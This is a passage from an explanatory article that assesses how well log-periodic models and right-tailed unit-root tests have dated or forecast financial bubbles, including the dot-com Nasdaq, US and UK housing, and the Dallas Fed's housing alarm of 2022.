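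The first round covered four assets. Each forecast gave a range of dates with a 60% chance of containing the end of the bubble, and a wider range with a 90% chance.

| Asset | 60% range | What happened | Forecasters' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 27 Oct to 29 Nov 2009 | Growth stalled; an 11% fall came about two weeks after the 90% range ended | Success |
| Euro corporate bonds | 27 Oct 2009 to 16 Jan 2010 | Growth had already slowed from 20% to 9.1% a year; largest fall 0.7% | Bubble ended before the forecast |
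| Gold | 5 Nov 2009 to 25 Feb 2010 | A 13% fall over 68 days began within the range | Success |
| Cotton | 31 Dec 2009 to 16 Mar 2010 | A 12% fall within the range, then a strong rebound | Partial success or failure |

The group could not change its forecasts once they were sealed, but it could still choose how to score them. Sornette and colleagues admitted at the outset that "one would have liked in principle to state a precise definition of successes". They settled on measures such as the largest fall, the share of days with rising prices and the smoothed growth rate. The Brazilian forecast counts as a success if a bubble can end in a stall, but as a near miss if it has to end in a fall. The results also lack a benchmark. There had been similar falls in cotton prices in the previous year, so a forecaster who picked dates at random might well have predicted one.

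On 3 May 2010 the group reported that gold had left its bubble. But the second volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010) then listed gold priced in Swiss francs among seven bubbles as of 12 May. The volume also gave end dates for palladium, platinum, the Nasdaq and an index of US property shares. The group published its evaluation of those forecasts separately on its website.

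In the third volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) named 27 bubbles and forecast end dates for 25. They later scored each diagnosis and end date as −1, 0 or 1, calling the scores "somewhat subjective". Of the 27 diagnoses, 24 received the top score of 1 and none received −1. At least 15 of the 25 end dates also scored 1, while those for Taiwan's stock index, Starbucks and the equipment-rental company United Rentals scored −1.

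One global sell-off accounts for most of the successes, so the round provides much less evidence than 25 separate forecasts would. At least 21 of the 27 assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November 2010, the last day of data in the analysis, and at least 13 of the 15 successful end dates were for assets in that group. The forecasters also graded their own work, again without comparing it with random dates.

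### The disputed bond forecast

Bouchaud, one of the method's inventors, was also one of its early critics. In *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?* (1998), he, Laloux, Potters and other colleagues at a French investment firm attacked the claim that log-periodic patterns could predict crashes. They objected to fitting seven or more parameters to noisy prices when there had been so few crashes to learn from. They also complained that the method's supporters had publicised a successful forecast of a market fall in October 1997 but kept quiet about a failure.

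According to Laloux and colleagues, a log-periodic analysis predicted that Japanese government bonds would crash at the end of May 1995. Jean-Pierre Aguilar, a co-author, bought $1 million of put options, which gain value when prices fall. The crash didn't come, and only careful trading prevented a loss.

Johansen gave a different account in *Comment on "Are financial crashes predictable?"*, writing that he had done the analysis in July 1995 and that it had pointed to about 19 August. The bonds then fell by 15.2% over 35 trading days, to a low on 4 October. In their *Reply to Johansen's comment*, Laloux, Potters and colleagues conceded that the forecast had been for August and that their trades had started on 13 July. They maintained that they had first heard of the forecast in May, but Johansen disputed this in *Remarks on reply to Johansen's comment*. Laloux and colleagues also denied that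 a gradual decline was a crash. A put option expires worthless if the price is still above the agreed level, so a fall that came too slowly was no use to Aguilar.

Johansen was right about the date, and the fall was large for bonds. But the two sides had not agreed beforehand on how to judge the forecast, and they used different standards. In any case, one disputed and one accepted success would be too few to validate the method, as Laloux and colleagues themselves pointed out.

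They also proposed a simpler check. If the oscillations shorten by a constant factor, the gaps between market lows should shrink by that factor too. Between 1994 and October 1997, successive major lows in the S&P 500 were 403, 182, 97 and 44 days apart, so each gap was roughly half the one before. The first three gaps implied a fourth of about 48 days, close to the actual 44. But the pattern also required another low about 20 days later, in late November, and none came. The Hang Seng had at least two extra lows that broke the sequence.

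### Tests by outsiders

Brée and Joseph tested the model on the Hang Seng from 1970 to 2008. They found 11 crashes, defined as falls of at least 25% within 60 weekdays of a peak that was the index's highest point in a year. The best-fitting curve had m and ω within the accepted ranges for seven of them. However, researchers had chosen those ranges after seeing all but three of the crashes, those of 1981, 2000 and 2007. Of these three, only 2007 had both values within the ranges. Even the 2007 fit wasn't a true forecast, because Brée and Joseph ended the data at a peak they had identified in hindsight.

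They also found that the published fits often contradicted the theory. In 18 of 30 cases from two earlier studies, the fitted curve fell at some point before the crash, which implies a negative crash hazard. Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou added the missing restriction, that the hazard can't be negative, in 2006. This makes the model consistent but doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. Hans-Christian Graf von Bothmer and Christian Meister had already tested the restriction on the Dow Jones index from 1912 to 2000, together with a range of 7 to 13 for ω. Their rule signalled a crash in only 65 of the 229 windows that were followed by one within a year.

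*On the Nature of the Stock Market* (Blok, 2000) reports a live test in which false alarms were the main problem. From 14 February to 12 May 2000, Blok refitted the curve each weekday to the value of a hypothetical portfolio of nine shares and some cash. The fits predicted 30 crashes in 63 weekdays. Technology shares did fall sharply in mid-April, and the forecasts had become more frequent early that month. The portfolio lost 0.2% on average on days with a predicted crash and gained 0.2% on other days. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 24% of the time, so the test provides only weak evidence of predictive value.

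However, Blok tested a crude version of the method. It started every search with the critical time set to the current day, a deliberate choice to favour false alarms over missed crashes. It also lacked the filters on m and ω and did not require neighbouring windows to agree. The test shows that an unfiltered fit is almost useless as an alarm, but it is weaker evidence about the procedure Sornette and Johansen recommend.

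### The defenders' evidence

Sornette and Johansen made the same complaint about several critics, who they said had accepted fits that an experienced user would reject. The complaint was reasonable, since some of those fits had values of m well above one. But they also wrote that they were "not going to divulge our technique and methodology for crash prediction", so it is hard to blame outsiders for misapplying the procedure.

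In one of several tests of their own, they picked 50 random 400-week windows from the history of the Dow Jones index. The model fitted eleven of them about as well as it fitted the windows before the 1929 and 1987 crashes, and six of those eleven also had parameters in the accepted ranges. All six came before the crashes of 1929, 1962 or 1987. The result is less impressive than it sounds because the ranges themselves came from the 1929 and 1987 crashes, so 1962 was the only new case.

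They also generated 1,000 artificial price histories with the GARCH model of volatility, and only two met their criteria. In the real data, six of 50 windows met them. This is reasonable evidence that real markets sometimes produce a pattern that GARCH rarely produces, though it doesn't establish that the pattern predicts crashes.

Their best evidence on prediction comes from the Hang Seng between 1980 and 1999. They moved a window of about 18 months forward a week at a time and obtained nine alarms. They counted five to seven as correct and two to four as false, and the method missed a fall of about 25% in 1990. To see whether luck could explain this, they divided the 20 years into 120 two-month periods, six of which contained a crash. Nine alarms placed at random would hit 0.45 crash periods on average, and the probability of hitting exactly five is about four in a million.

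That figure is far too favourable, because Sornette and Johansen had used some of the same Hong Kong crashes to set the filters. It also counts a late alarm as correct. The first "correct" alarm ran from early August to early September 1981, but Brée and Joseph date the market's peak to 17 July. An investor who sold on the alarm would have avoided part of the fall but would have had no warning of the peak.

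Researchers also disagree about how early the model can warn of a crash. Feigenbaum found that the oscillations before the 1987 crash were no longer statistically significant once he removed the last year of data. The best remaining fit predicted a crash in June 1986, more than a year too early. Sornette and Johansen called this test naive because the curve bends most sharply near the end, so the final months contain most of the information. The mathematics supports them, but it also means the method may be unable to identify a bubble until shortly before it ends.

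Johansen and Sornette have also made public forecasts. On 25 January 1999 they posted a prediction that Japan's Nikkei index would recover that year, which *Evaluation of the quantitative prediction of a trend reversal* examines. They regard it as a success and complain that critics dismissed it as luck. Isolated successes will always be open to that objection, and the best answer would be a long series of forecasts scored by fixed rules.

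### Adding news and hype

A recent version of the model tries to improve on prices alone by adding information about the mood of the market. Cao, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, start by fitting the usual curve to a share price. They measure how far the actual price lies above or below the curve, and divide by the largest gap so far. They then add two measures from news articles. The hype index is the company's share of all articles about a reference group of companies, and the sentiment score measures whether the coverage is positive or negative. When the price is above the curve, the result is

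Bubble Score = scaled gap + α₁ × hype + α₂ × sentiment

where α₁ and α₂ are weights. When the price is below the curve, they subtract hype instead of adding it. A score above 0.8 for at least ten trading days counts as a bubble, and a score below −0.8 as a "negative bubble", or period of underpricing.

This definition departs from the original LPPLS theory, in which the accelerating curve is itself the sign of a bubble. A price that followed the curve perfectly would have a gap of zero, so without hype or sentiment its Bubble Score would also be zero. The score mainly detects prices that deviate from the curve, possibly because the curve fits badly.

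Cao and colleagues then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to predict the Bubble Score over the next five trading days. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.625 with the actual scores. But those scores come from their own formula, so the correlation measures how well the network predicts the formula's output, not how often a high score corresponds to a real bubble. The comparison also lacks a simple benchmark, such as assuming tomorrow's score will equal today's.

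Trading results offer a more independent check, but here they are weak evidence that the method can recognise bubbles. Cao and colleagues report an average annualised return of 34.1% on US real-estate shares, compared with 16.6% for a simpler strategy based directly on the Bubble Score. The test of the network covered one sector for only 14 months, from November 2023 to December 2024, and the results for its showcase company, Anywhere Real Estate, rest on two or three trades. Cao and colleagues also identified the best of the five forecast horizons for each share after seeing the results.

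Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their Bubble Score can label justified growth as a bubble. Their example is the chipmaker Nvidia, whose earnings and innovation between 2018 and 2022 may have warranted a price that rose faster than exponentially. To try to address this, they give the network valuation ratios, such as price to earnings, along with prices and news. But they still train it to reproduce the Bubble Score, which is calculated without earnings. If the score wrongly labels Nvidia's growth as a bubble, a network that predicts the score perfectly will mislabel it too.

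## Did these methods give usable warning of the dot-com crash?

The Nasdaq Composite closed at a record 5,049 on 10 March 2000. By 9 October 2002 it had fallen to 1,114, a loss of 78%. Right-tailed tests date the start of the bubble well before the peak, in some cases almost five years earlier. But researchers published those dates long after the crash, and selling years too early can cost an investor more than the crash.

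The weakest evidence for a warning method is a fit made after the crash, when the analyst knows where the peak was. A pseudo-real-time test is better because each result uses only data up to its own date, but its designers still knew the outcome and could choose the index, starting year and threshold to match it. A forecast published in advance is the strongest evidence because nobody can adjust it later.

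All the right-tailed test results for the 1990s Nasdaq discussed here are pseudo-real-time. Phillips and colleagues released their PWY working paper in November 2007, more than seven years after the peak, and the journal version followed in 2011. The PSY method dates from 2015, and SV-ADF from 2026.

Hindsight matters less for PWY than these dates suggest. Each of its regressions is an ordinary ADF test, and its threshold for dating a bubble comes from standard statistical tables. An econometrician in 1995 could have run the same regression on the same prices and got the same warning. But econometricians had little reason to run it. As late as 1997, a leading finance textbook by John Campbell, Andrew Lo and Craig MacKinlay reported little evidence of explosive behaviour in share prices.

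The best-known warning of the time came from judgement rather than a test. On 5 December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices too high. Share prices fell 2% to 4% in several countries the next day, then resumed their rise. Phillips and colleagues present their test as an answer to Greenspan's question.

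### The dates

The PWY study used monthly values of the Nasdaq Composite from February 1973 to June 2005, adjusted for inflation and converted to logarithms. The first regression covered the period to April 1976, and each later one added a month. A single ADF test on all 389 months gave −0.826, below the 5% critical value of −0.08, and showed no sign of a bubble. The largest ADF statistic from the growing samples, called the SADF, was 2.894, well above its 1% critical value of 2.094. The same test on dividends found no explosive behavior. If the discount rate was constant, explosive prices without explosive dividends imply a bubble, though some economists have argued that the valuations of the 1990s were rational.

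The PWY statistic first crossed its dating threshold in June 1995, peaked in February 2000 and was back below the threshold by August 2001. When Phillips and colleagues started the data in January 1990 instead, the signal again began in June 1995 but ended in October 2000. Sarkar and Wells date the end of the PWY episode to September 2000. The start date is therefore more robust than the end date. Sarkar and Wells's own SV-ADF test puts the start in early April 1995.

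Chen and colleagues applied PSY to much the same series, the logarithm of the inflation-adjusted Nasdaq, from January 1975 to December 2005. The method flagged May 1996 and November 1999 to March 2000. The GSADF statistic was 2.199, just above the 5% critical value of 2.175 and well below the 1% value of 2.660.

| Method | Nasdaq data | Alarm starts | Alarm ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWY | 1973–2005 | June 1995 | August 2001 |
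| PWY | From 1990 | June 1995 | October 2000 |
| PWY, as cited by Sarkar and Wells | Not given | June 1995 | September 2000 |
| SV-ADF | 1982–2012 | April 1995 | September 2000 |
| PSY, first episode | 1975–2005 | May 1996 | May 1996 |
| PSY, second episode | 1975–2005 | November 1999 | March 2000 |
| PSY | 1975–2025 | November 1999 | March 2000 |

Sarkar and Wells consider the earlier SV-ADF date an advantage for real-time monitoring. But under their rule for daily data, a spell must last two months to count as a bubble, which is then dated from the spell's first day. If they used the same rule here, an analyst could not have confirmed the April alarm before June, the same month as the PWY alarm.

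### Why the start dates differ by more than four years

The PWY and PSY dates come from nearly the same prices, so the gap between June 1995 and November 1999 must come mainly from the methods. They differ most in how strong the evidence has to be before they signal a bubble.

PWY dates a bubble by comparing each month's ADF statistic with −0.08, the critical value for a single test. A statistic of −0.05 therefore counts as an alarm, even though the estimated φ is slightly below one. An analyst who applies this threshold every month for decades has many chances of a false alarm. In simulations by Phillips and colleagues, 10% of random walks rose above 1.184 at some point in the record, so more than 10% must have passed −0.08.

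The full PWY procedure guards against this by first requiring the largest statistic in the whole record to exceed the SADF critical value, which is 1.468 at the 5% level. The Nasdaq passed this test easily, but only because of data from later in the boom. In June 1995 the statistic had only just crossed −0.08, so an analyst then would have had a signal that random walks often produce, without the later evidence that made it convincing.

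From the start, PSY requires stronger evidence than PWY does, because BSADF searches many windows each month and so has a higher critical value. A moderate run-up can therefore trigger PWY but not PSY.

But PSY isn't always late. In their 2015 study, Phillips and colleagues applied it to the S&P 500's price-dividend ratio and found that the dot-com episode ran from the second half of 1995 to August 2001, much like the PWY episode for the Nasdaq. That study used a different index, a longer record and a ratio instead of prices alone, so the choice of series can matter as much as the choice of test.

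The test results also depend on details of the regression. Phillips and colleagues reported an ADF statistic of 2.309 for the 120 months from January 1990 to December 1999. Chen and colleagues searched a sample that includes those months, and GSADF is the largest value over all windows, so theirs should have been at least 2.309, but they reported 2.199. The two studies must have used different numbers of lags or slightly different data. They took the Nasdaq from different databases, and Phillips and colleagues chose the number of lags separately for each regression, starting from twelve. The discrepancy of 0.11 is more than four times the margin of 0.024 by which the PSY result cleared its 5% critical value.

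### How real was the real-time alarm?

The PSY dates also depend on data that nobody had in the 1990s. The BSADF statistic for a given month uses only prices up to that month, but the usual rule sets the minimum window according to the length of the whole record. For the 372 months from 1975 to 2005, the minimum window is 38 months. An analyst applying the rule in May 1996 would have had 257 months of data and a minimum window of 31 months.

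Extending the data to 2025 raises the minimum window to 50 months and changes the critical values. The GSADF statistic stays at 2.199, because its maximum still comes from the dot-com years, but the 5% critical value rises to 2.239. The Nasdaq then passes the test only at the 10% level, and the May 1996 alarm disappears even though the prices before that date are unchanged. Subtracting an estimated technology component from prices also removes the alarm. Because later data can remove an alarm like this, it is a poor basis for a decision at the time.

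The usual minimum-duration rule would also have excluded the main Nasdaq episode, which lasted only five months. The minimum, log(T), is 5.9 months for this sample. An analyst who waited for a sixth month before declaring a bubble would have waited until April 2000, when the crash had begun and the test no longer signalled a bubble. Chen and colleagues report this episode, and a one-month episode in May 1996, without applying the rule.

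The November 1999 alarm was therefore fragile as well as late. An analyst who skipped the duration filter would have had a signal about three months before the peak. But the GSADF statistic could not then have been higher than the 2.199 it eventually reached, so the evidence for a bubble anywhere in the record was marginal at best.

### What an alarm was worth

How much an investor gains by selling on an alarm depends on the price they could later buy back at. The table shows the Nasdaq's close at the end of each alarm month, how much further it rose to the March 2000 peak, and how the October 2002 low compared with that close.

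| Alarm | Nasdaq at month end | Further rise to the peak | October 2002 low compared with alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV-ADF, April 1995 | 844 | 498% | 32% higher |
| PWY, June 1995 | 933 | 441% | 19% higher |
| PSY, May 1996 | 1,243 | 306% | 10% lower |
| PSY, November 1999 | 3,336 | 51% | 67% lower |

An investor who sold on the PWY alarm in June 1995 missed a more than fivefold rise. The Nasdaq never closed below its June 1995 level again, so that investor could only have bought back at a higher price. Someone who held through the boom and crash was still 19% ahead at the bottom, before dividends.

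Two adjustments make the early alarm look somewhat better. Consumer prices rose by about 19% between June 1995 and October 2002, so after inflation the low was almost equal to the June 1995 level. (At its March 2009 low, the index was about 3% below that level in real terms.) The seller would also have earned interest. At 4.5% a year, close to what short-term US government debt paid then, $933 would have grown to about $1,290 by October 2002, or 15% more than the index. The seller had to buy back near the low to keep that advantage, because by the end of 2003 the Nasdaq was above 2,000 and the cash was worth about $1,360.

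The May 1996 alarm was only a little better. The Nasdaq fell briefly to about 1,042 in July 1996, so a seller who bought back within two months could have saved up to 16%. A seller who waited for the boom to end could have saved at most 10%, and only by buying back in the second half of 2002, more than six years after the alarm.

The November 1999 alarm would have been valuable to an investor who sold and could tolerate missing the final surge. The Nasdaq rose another 51% in just over three months, but on 14 April 2000 it closed at 3,321, slightly below its level at the alarm. The investor would then have avoided most of the long decline. But someone who bet against the index at the alarm would have had a paper loss of half the original stake by 10 March.

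The test also doesn't show when to return to the market, and its end dates are a poor guide. PSY's last alarm month was March 2000. An investor who sold at the end of November and bought back at the end of April, once the alarm was off, would have re-entered with the index at 3,861, 16% above the selling price. The index then fell by another 71%. PSY detects explosive growth, so its alarm ends when that growth stops, even if the price is still far too high.

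Waiting for the alarm to end before selling would have worked well in April 2000. But an investor following the same rule would have sold in June 1996, with the Nasdaq at 1,185, before it more than quadrupled. The alarm ended in August 2001 on PWY's full record, after the Nasdaq had fallen 64% from its peak, and in October 2000 on the shorter record, after a 33% fall.

A central bank may value an early alarm more than an investor does. The bank doesn't need to buy back shares, and it can act while a bubble is small, for instance by discouraging people from borrowing to buy shares. Almost five years' notice might be useful for that. However, the bank would need to know how overpriced the market was, which Phillips and colleagues could only illustrate with an assumption.

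Phillips and colleagues estimated φ from January 1990 to June 2000 and, after correcting for downward bias, obtained 1.04 a month. If the Nasdaq was 10% overpriced in June 1995, the logarithm of the ratio of price to fundamental value was 0.095. After 60 months of growth at 4% a month, it would have been 0.095 × 1.04⁶⁰, or about 1.0, making the price 2.73 times fundamental value. The index's peak was 2.59 times its level at the end of 2001 and 3.78 times its level at the end of 2002. Phillips and colleagues considered the 2.73 estimate a reasonable match.

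The match depends heavily on the overpricing assumed for June 1995. If it was 5%, the same calculation gives a price 1.67 times fundamental value in June 2000. If it was 20%, the price is 6.8 times fundamental value. The comparison also treats prices after the crash as fundamental value, which nobody could observe in 1995, and the estimate of 1.04 uses data from after the peak. In real time, the Federal Reserve could have learned from the alarm that prices were accelerating, but not whether they were 5% or 20% too high.

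A smaller calculation by Phillips and colleagues also shows why the early estimates should have been treated with caution. They assumed that the index was 10% overpriced at the time of Greenspan's speech and applied a growth rate of 3.3% a month, estimated from the 1990s alone. By March 2000 the index would have been only about 40% overpriced. It then fell 78%, which means its peak was about 4.5 times its eventual level, far more than 40% overpricing would explain. Either the initial overpricing was larger, the bubble grew faster, or part of the fall reflected a loss of fundamental value.

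### The log-periodic record

The log-periodic model could in principle have forecast when the bubble would end. Johansen and Sornette applied it in *The Nasdaq crash of April 2000*, which they wrote within days of the 10% fall on 14 April. They dated the bubble from spring 1997 and found that its path fitted their formula, with strong similarities to the boom before the 1929 crash. This shows that the formula can describe the boom, but investors could not have used the fit to get out because it was made after the fall.

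In 2001 Sornette and Johansen added a different argument for predictability. They studied drawdowns, the cumulative losses from a peak to the next low, in the Nasdaq and the Dow Jones index, and found that the largest did not fit the statistical distribution that described the rest. They suggested that some process amplifies ordinary falls into very large ones, which might make crashes easier to predict than smaller moves. Such a process is plausible, since panic or forced selling could lower prices and cause more selling. But it could amplify a crash that began without any warning sign, so unusual drawdowns are not evidence that log-periodic waves precede crashes.

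Blok tested a crude version of the model live through the spring of 2000, but it gave far too many false alarms for an investor to act on.

Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou made a proper forecast after the crash. In *The US 2000–2002 Market Descent*, written in late summer 2002, they treated the S&P 500's decline since August 2000 as an "anti-bubble", using the log-periodic model in reverse. The critical time, t_c, is the start of the decline, and the formula uses the time elapsed since then, t − t_c, instead of the time remaining, so the oscillations get longer instead of shorter. They reported that the oscillations were highly statistically significant and that the index closely resembled Japan's Nikkei eleven years earlier.

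The resemblance to Japan suggested a long slump, because Japanese shares had kept falling for years. Sornette and Zhou expected the S&P 500 to rise until the end of 2002 or the first quarter of 2003, and then to decline severely until the first half of 2004.

| Date | S&P 500 |
|---|---|
| End of August 2002 | 916 |
| 9 October 2002 | 777 |
| End of December 2002 | 880 |
| End of March 2003 | 848 |
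| End of December 2003 | 1,112 |
| End of June 2004 | 1,141 |

The main forecast failed. The S&P 500 had already reached its low in October 2002, and it gained about 35% between the end of March 2003 and the end of June 2004, a period when it was forecast to fall steeply. The forecast of a rise in late 2002 was at best half right, since the index first fell by 15% and ended the year 4% below its August level. An investor who followed the forecast would have stayed out of the market for the first year of a long recovery.

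Sornette and Zhou got the direction of the market wrong despite a close fit, significant oscillations and a historical parallel. One failure doesn't refute the model, but it makes the equally good fit to the boom before April 2000 much less persuasive as evidence that the model could have predicted the crash.

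## Did they give usable warning in housing?

Housing suits these tests better than internet shares did. A house earns rent, or saves its owner from paying it, so an analyst can compare its price with an existing cash flow. Researchers also published several housing warnings while prices were still rising, so the housing record provides a fairer test than the dot-com record.

### Dating the subprime boom

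Phillips and Yu (2011), in *Dating the timeline of financial bubbles during the subprime crisis*, applied a modified PWY test to the housing boom that ended in 2006. They divided the S&P Case–Shiller index of house prices in ten large US cities by a measure of rents, monthly from January 1990 to January 2009. This ratio more than doubled between September 1996 and February 2006. A single test on all 229 months gave a statistic of −0.30, below the 5% critical value of −0.08, so it found no bubble. When they repeated the test on progressively longer samples, the largest statistic was 14.9, far above the 1% critical value of about 2.

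They dated the start of the bubble to February 2002, four years before the ratio peaked, and its end to December 2007. The end date was 22 months after the peak and four months after the subprime mortgage crisis became public in August 2007, so, as with the Nasdaq, it came too late to be a useful signal to sell.

Phillips and Yu submitted their paper in May 2010, so these dates are hindsight too. They are not quite pseudo-real-time either, because the procedure runs the test twice. It finds an alarm with ordinary PWY, uses the data before that alarm to choose a better starting month, and reruns the test from that month. Phillips and Yu expect the second run to give an earlier date, if it changes the date at all, so an analyst working at the time might have seen the alarm somewhat later than February 2002.

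In other respects this alarm was stronger than the Nasdaq's. Phillips and Yu used a threshold of about 1 instead of −0.08, so a weak signal could not trigger it. But the high peak of 14.9 may partly reflect momentum. Each month's Case–Shiller figure is a three-month average, which makes consecutive monthly changes similar, and the regression they set out has no lagged changes to account for this.

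Four years' notice could have helped a bank regulator, who might have tightened lending rules early in the boom. It was much less useful to a homeowner. House prices in the ten cities fell by about a third after 2006, but even at their low in 2012 they were above their February 2002 level.

Part of the rise also turned out to be justified. *The 2000s Housing Cycle With 2020 Hindsight* (Chodorow-Reich, Guren and McQuade, 2022) describes the period as a boom, a bust and a rebound. It finds that long-run fundamentals such as income and housing supply predict which cities' prices grew most between 1997 and 2019 and which cities had the largest booms and busts. In the paper's model, households see real improvements and become too optimistic about them. An explosive ratio would then be a sign of both mania and genuine growth.

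Phillips and Yu also tested other markets, and in the bond market their test labelled a panic a bubble. They dated the bubble from 22 September 2008 to 20 April 2009, using the gap between the interest rates on riskier and safer company bonds. That gap widened because investors fled the riskier bonds after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

### Forecasts made in advance

Sornette's group published housing forecasts before the outcomes were known. Zhou and Sornette released their first in March 2003, in *2000-2003 Real Estate Bubble in the UK but not in the USA*. They fitted the log-periodic model to six versions of the Halifax index of UK house prices, using data from December 1992 onward, and concluded that a UK bubble could burst around the end of 2003. Three versions of the formula gave different dates.

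| Version of the formula | Critical times across the six series | Exponent m |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the price | 28 Nov to 27 Dec 2003 | 0.01 |
| Price itself | 21 Feb to 13 Aug 2004 | −0.59 to −0.34 |
| Logarithm, with an extra wave | 25 Nov 2003 to 20 Jan 2004 | 0.01 to 0.07 |

None of these fits would have passed the filter that Sornette and Johansen used for the Hang Seng, which required m to lie between 0.1 and 0.8. Such a filter matters because a curve can track past prices closely and still make no sense as a forecast. With the first version's published parameters for the main index, the curve rises from about 440 some 250 days before the critical time to about four quadrillion at the critical time.

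UK house-price growth slowed in mid-2004. Two years after their forecast, Zhou and Sornette counted this as the turning point, which the second version had predicted correctly and the first had put half a year too early. But in 2003 they had considered the second version less plausible, because a negative m implies an infinite price at the critical time. UK prices also did not peak in 2004, so the forecast was right only if a pause in a long boom counts as the end of a bubble. *Symmetric thermal optimal path and time-dependent lead-lag relationship* (2014) puts the UK peak more than a year after the US one, which would be at least three years after the forecast dates.

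Zhou and Sornette's 2003 paper found "no evidence whatsoever of a bubble" in the US. New-house prices had grown at a steady rate in every region, as had prices in California, Los Angeles and San Francisco over the latest six years. Phillips and Yu later dated the start of the US bubble to February 2002, more than a year before that finding. The two methods gave conflicting results for the same market, but they also used different data. Phillips and Yu used prices relative to rents in ten big cities, while Zhou and Sornette used average prices of new houses over whole regions.

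In *Is There a Real-Estate Bubble in the US?* (June 2005), Zhou and Sornette changed their verdict. The table compares the two papers by region. Growth rates are adjusted for inflation, and the critical times come from the simple power law without oscillations.

| Region | Yearly growth, 1992–2002 | Clear acceleration by 2005? | Fitted critical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US | 2.3% | Yes | Start of 2006 |
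| Northeast | 2.5% | Yes | March 2005 |
| Midwest | 1.6% | No | March 2005 |
| South | 1.9% | No | March 2005 |
| West | 3.5% | Yes | Spring 2008 |

Zhou and Sornette considered these critical times unreliable because such fits tend to place the end of a bubble close to the last data point. They also sorted the states by eye, without a formal test. Prices had grown steadily in 21 states, had recently accelerated in eight, and showed a clear bubble in the other 21 and the District of Columbia. Most of this last group were in the Northeast and West.

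Zhou and Sornette's main forecast, made publicly a year ahead, was that the turning point in house prices would "probably occur around mid-2006". This was very accurate. Their later paper, *Analysis of the real estate market in Las Vegas* (2007), reported that the ten-city Case–Shiller index had peaked in June 2006 and the 20-city index in July. Most of the individual cities also peaked around the middle of that year, though Miami and Seattle peaked somewhat later.

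It is harder to say why the forecast succeeded, because its date came from fitting the log-periodic model to daily values of the "S&P 500 Home Index" up to May 2005, not to house prices. House-price indices are monthly or quarterly, so a daily index with that name probably tracked homebuilders' shares, which peaked in the summer of 2005. If it did, the forecast was about a year late for the shares it was based on, although it was right for house prices.

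A model can also correctly identify the end of a price acceleration while prices are still far too high, as happened in Las Vegas. Zhou and Sornette analysed 27 postal districts of the city and found a bubble only from about 2003 to mid-2004. By 2005 growth had slowed to roughly its earlier pace, and they concluded that the local bubble had ended two years before the national one. House prices in Las Vegas then fell by more than half between 2006 and 2012, so anyone who took the slowdown as a sign of safety would have lost heavily.

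### The Dallas Fed's alarm of March 2022

The clearest real-time test of a right-tailed method began on 29 March 2022. Coulter, Grossman and colleagues, in *Real-time market monitoring finds signs of brewing U.S. housing bubble*, warned that US house prices were again losing touch with fundamentals. The article came from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, and its authors included Peter Phillips and Shuping Shi, two of the three inventors of PSY. They used quarterly data up to September 2021 and looked for explosive behaviour in four series:

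1. House prices after inflation. These had been explosive for more than five quarters.
2. The ratio of prices to rents. It had soared since the start of 2020.
3. The part of the price-to-rent ratio that fundamentals could not explain. It had become explosive in 2021.
4. The ratio of prices to disposable income. It was close to the threshold but had not crossed it.

The third series is the most informative, because a high price-to-rent ratio may simply reflect low interest rates. Coulter and colleagues first estimated how the ratio had depended on earlier values of income per person, rents and long-term interest rates. In simplified form,

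price-to-rent ratioₜ = a + b₁ × incomeₜ₋₁ + b₂ × rentₜ₋₁ + b₃ × interest rateₜ₋₁ + uₜ

They estimated the coefficients on data up to the end of 2019, so that the pandemic boom could not influence them. The residual, uₜ, is the gap between the actual ratio and the ratio predicted from fundamentals. A right-tailed test on uₜ then checks for explosive growth in that gap.

This removes only the fundamentals included in the equation. If remote work made people willing to pay more for space, or a shortage of materials held back building, the effect would appear in the residual and look like speculation. The result can therefore depend on the choice of controls. *Speculative Bubbles or Market Fundamentals?* (Shi, 2016) examined the US as a whole and 23 regional markets from 1978 to 2012. After allowing for interest rates, income, employment and population growth, it found bubbles in far fewer markets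 than ordinary PSY did. *Diagnosing housing fever with an econometric thermometer* (Phillips and Shi, 2021) likewise found that results for eight Australian cities were sensitive to how it controlled for fundamentals.

Controls can also hide a real bubble. Zhou and Sornette discuss a 2005 analysis in which Himmelberg and colleagues, from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared the costs of owning and renting in 46 metropolitan areas. They found that houses in most cities did not look overvalued in 2004. But they subtracted the price gains that owners could expect from the cost of owning. If those expectations came from the boom itself, the boom made owning look less expensive and high prices look justified.

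### What happened to prices

Coulter and colleagues raised the alarm without forecasting a crash. They did not expect a correction to do as much damage as the 2007–09 crisis, because households had less debt. In *‘This might be a housing bubble,’ says Dallas Fed economist*, Lambert (2022) interviewed one of them, Enrique Martínez García, that spring. He thought the market looked like a bubble, but expected prices to rise slightly over the next 12 months, even after inflation.

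By then the average 30-year mortgage rate had risen from 3.11% to 5.09% in five months, which raised the monthly payment on a $500,000 loan from $2,138 to $2,712. The rate passed 6% by the end of September. In a follow-up article, *Skimming U.S. housing froth a delicate, daunting task*, Martínez García reported that prices had risen 24.3% after inflation between early 2020 and the second quarter of 2022. All three headline series, including the price-to-income ratio, were now explosive. In his pessimistic scenario, prices would fall 15% to 20% after inflation.

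Lambert (2022) wrote that by November it was "no longer taboo" to use the word "bubble", but no national fall of that size followed. The national Case–Shiller index, before seasonal adjustment, fell by about 5% between June 2022 and January 2023 and was back at a record by the summer of 2023. According to Fort Worth Inc., a business magazine, the market softened again in 2025 but avoided the sharper downturn that many analysts had expected.

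In the latest figures, house prices rose more slowly than consumer prices. House prices rose 2.1% nationally over the year, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P Cotality Case-Shiller Index Reports Annual Gain in September 2026* (2026). Consumer prices rose 3.7%, and inflation-adjusted house prices were lower than a year earlier for the 16th month in a row, according to McBride's *Case-Shiller* (2026). House prices rose 6.9% in Chicago and fell 1.9% in Seattle. A separate government index rose 2.5% over the year to the third quarter, with gains in all nine regions of the country, according to Mortgage News Daily's *Home Price Appreciation Remains Positive*.

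In September 2026 the national index was roughly 9% above its June 2022 peak. Consumer prices had risen by about 14% over the same period, so house prices were down roughly 4% after inflation, which left most of the pandemic gain in place.

### Right, early or false?

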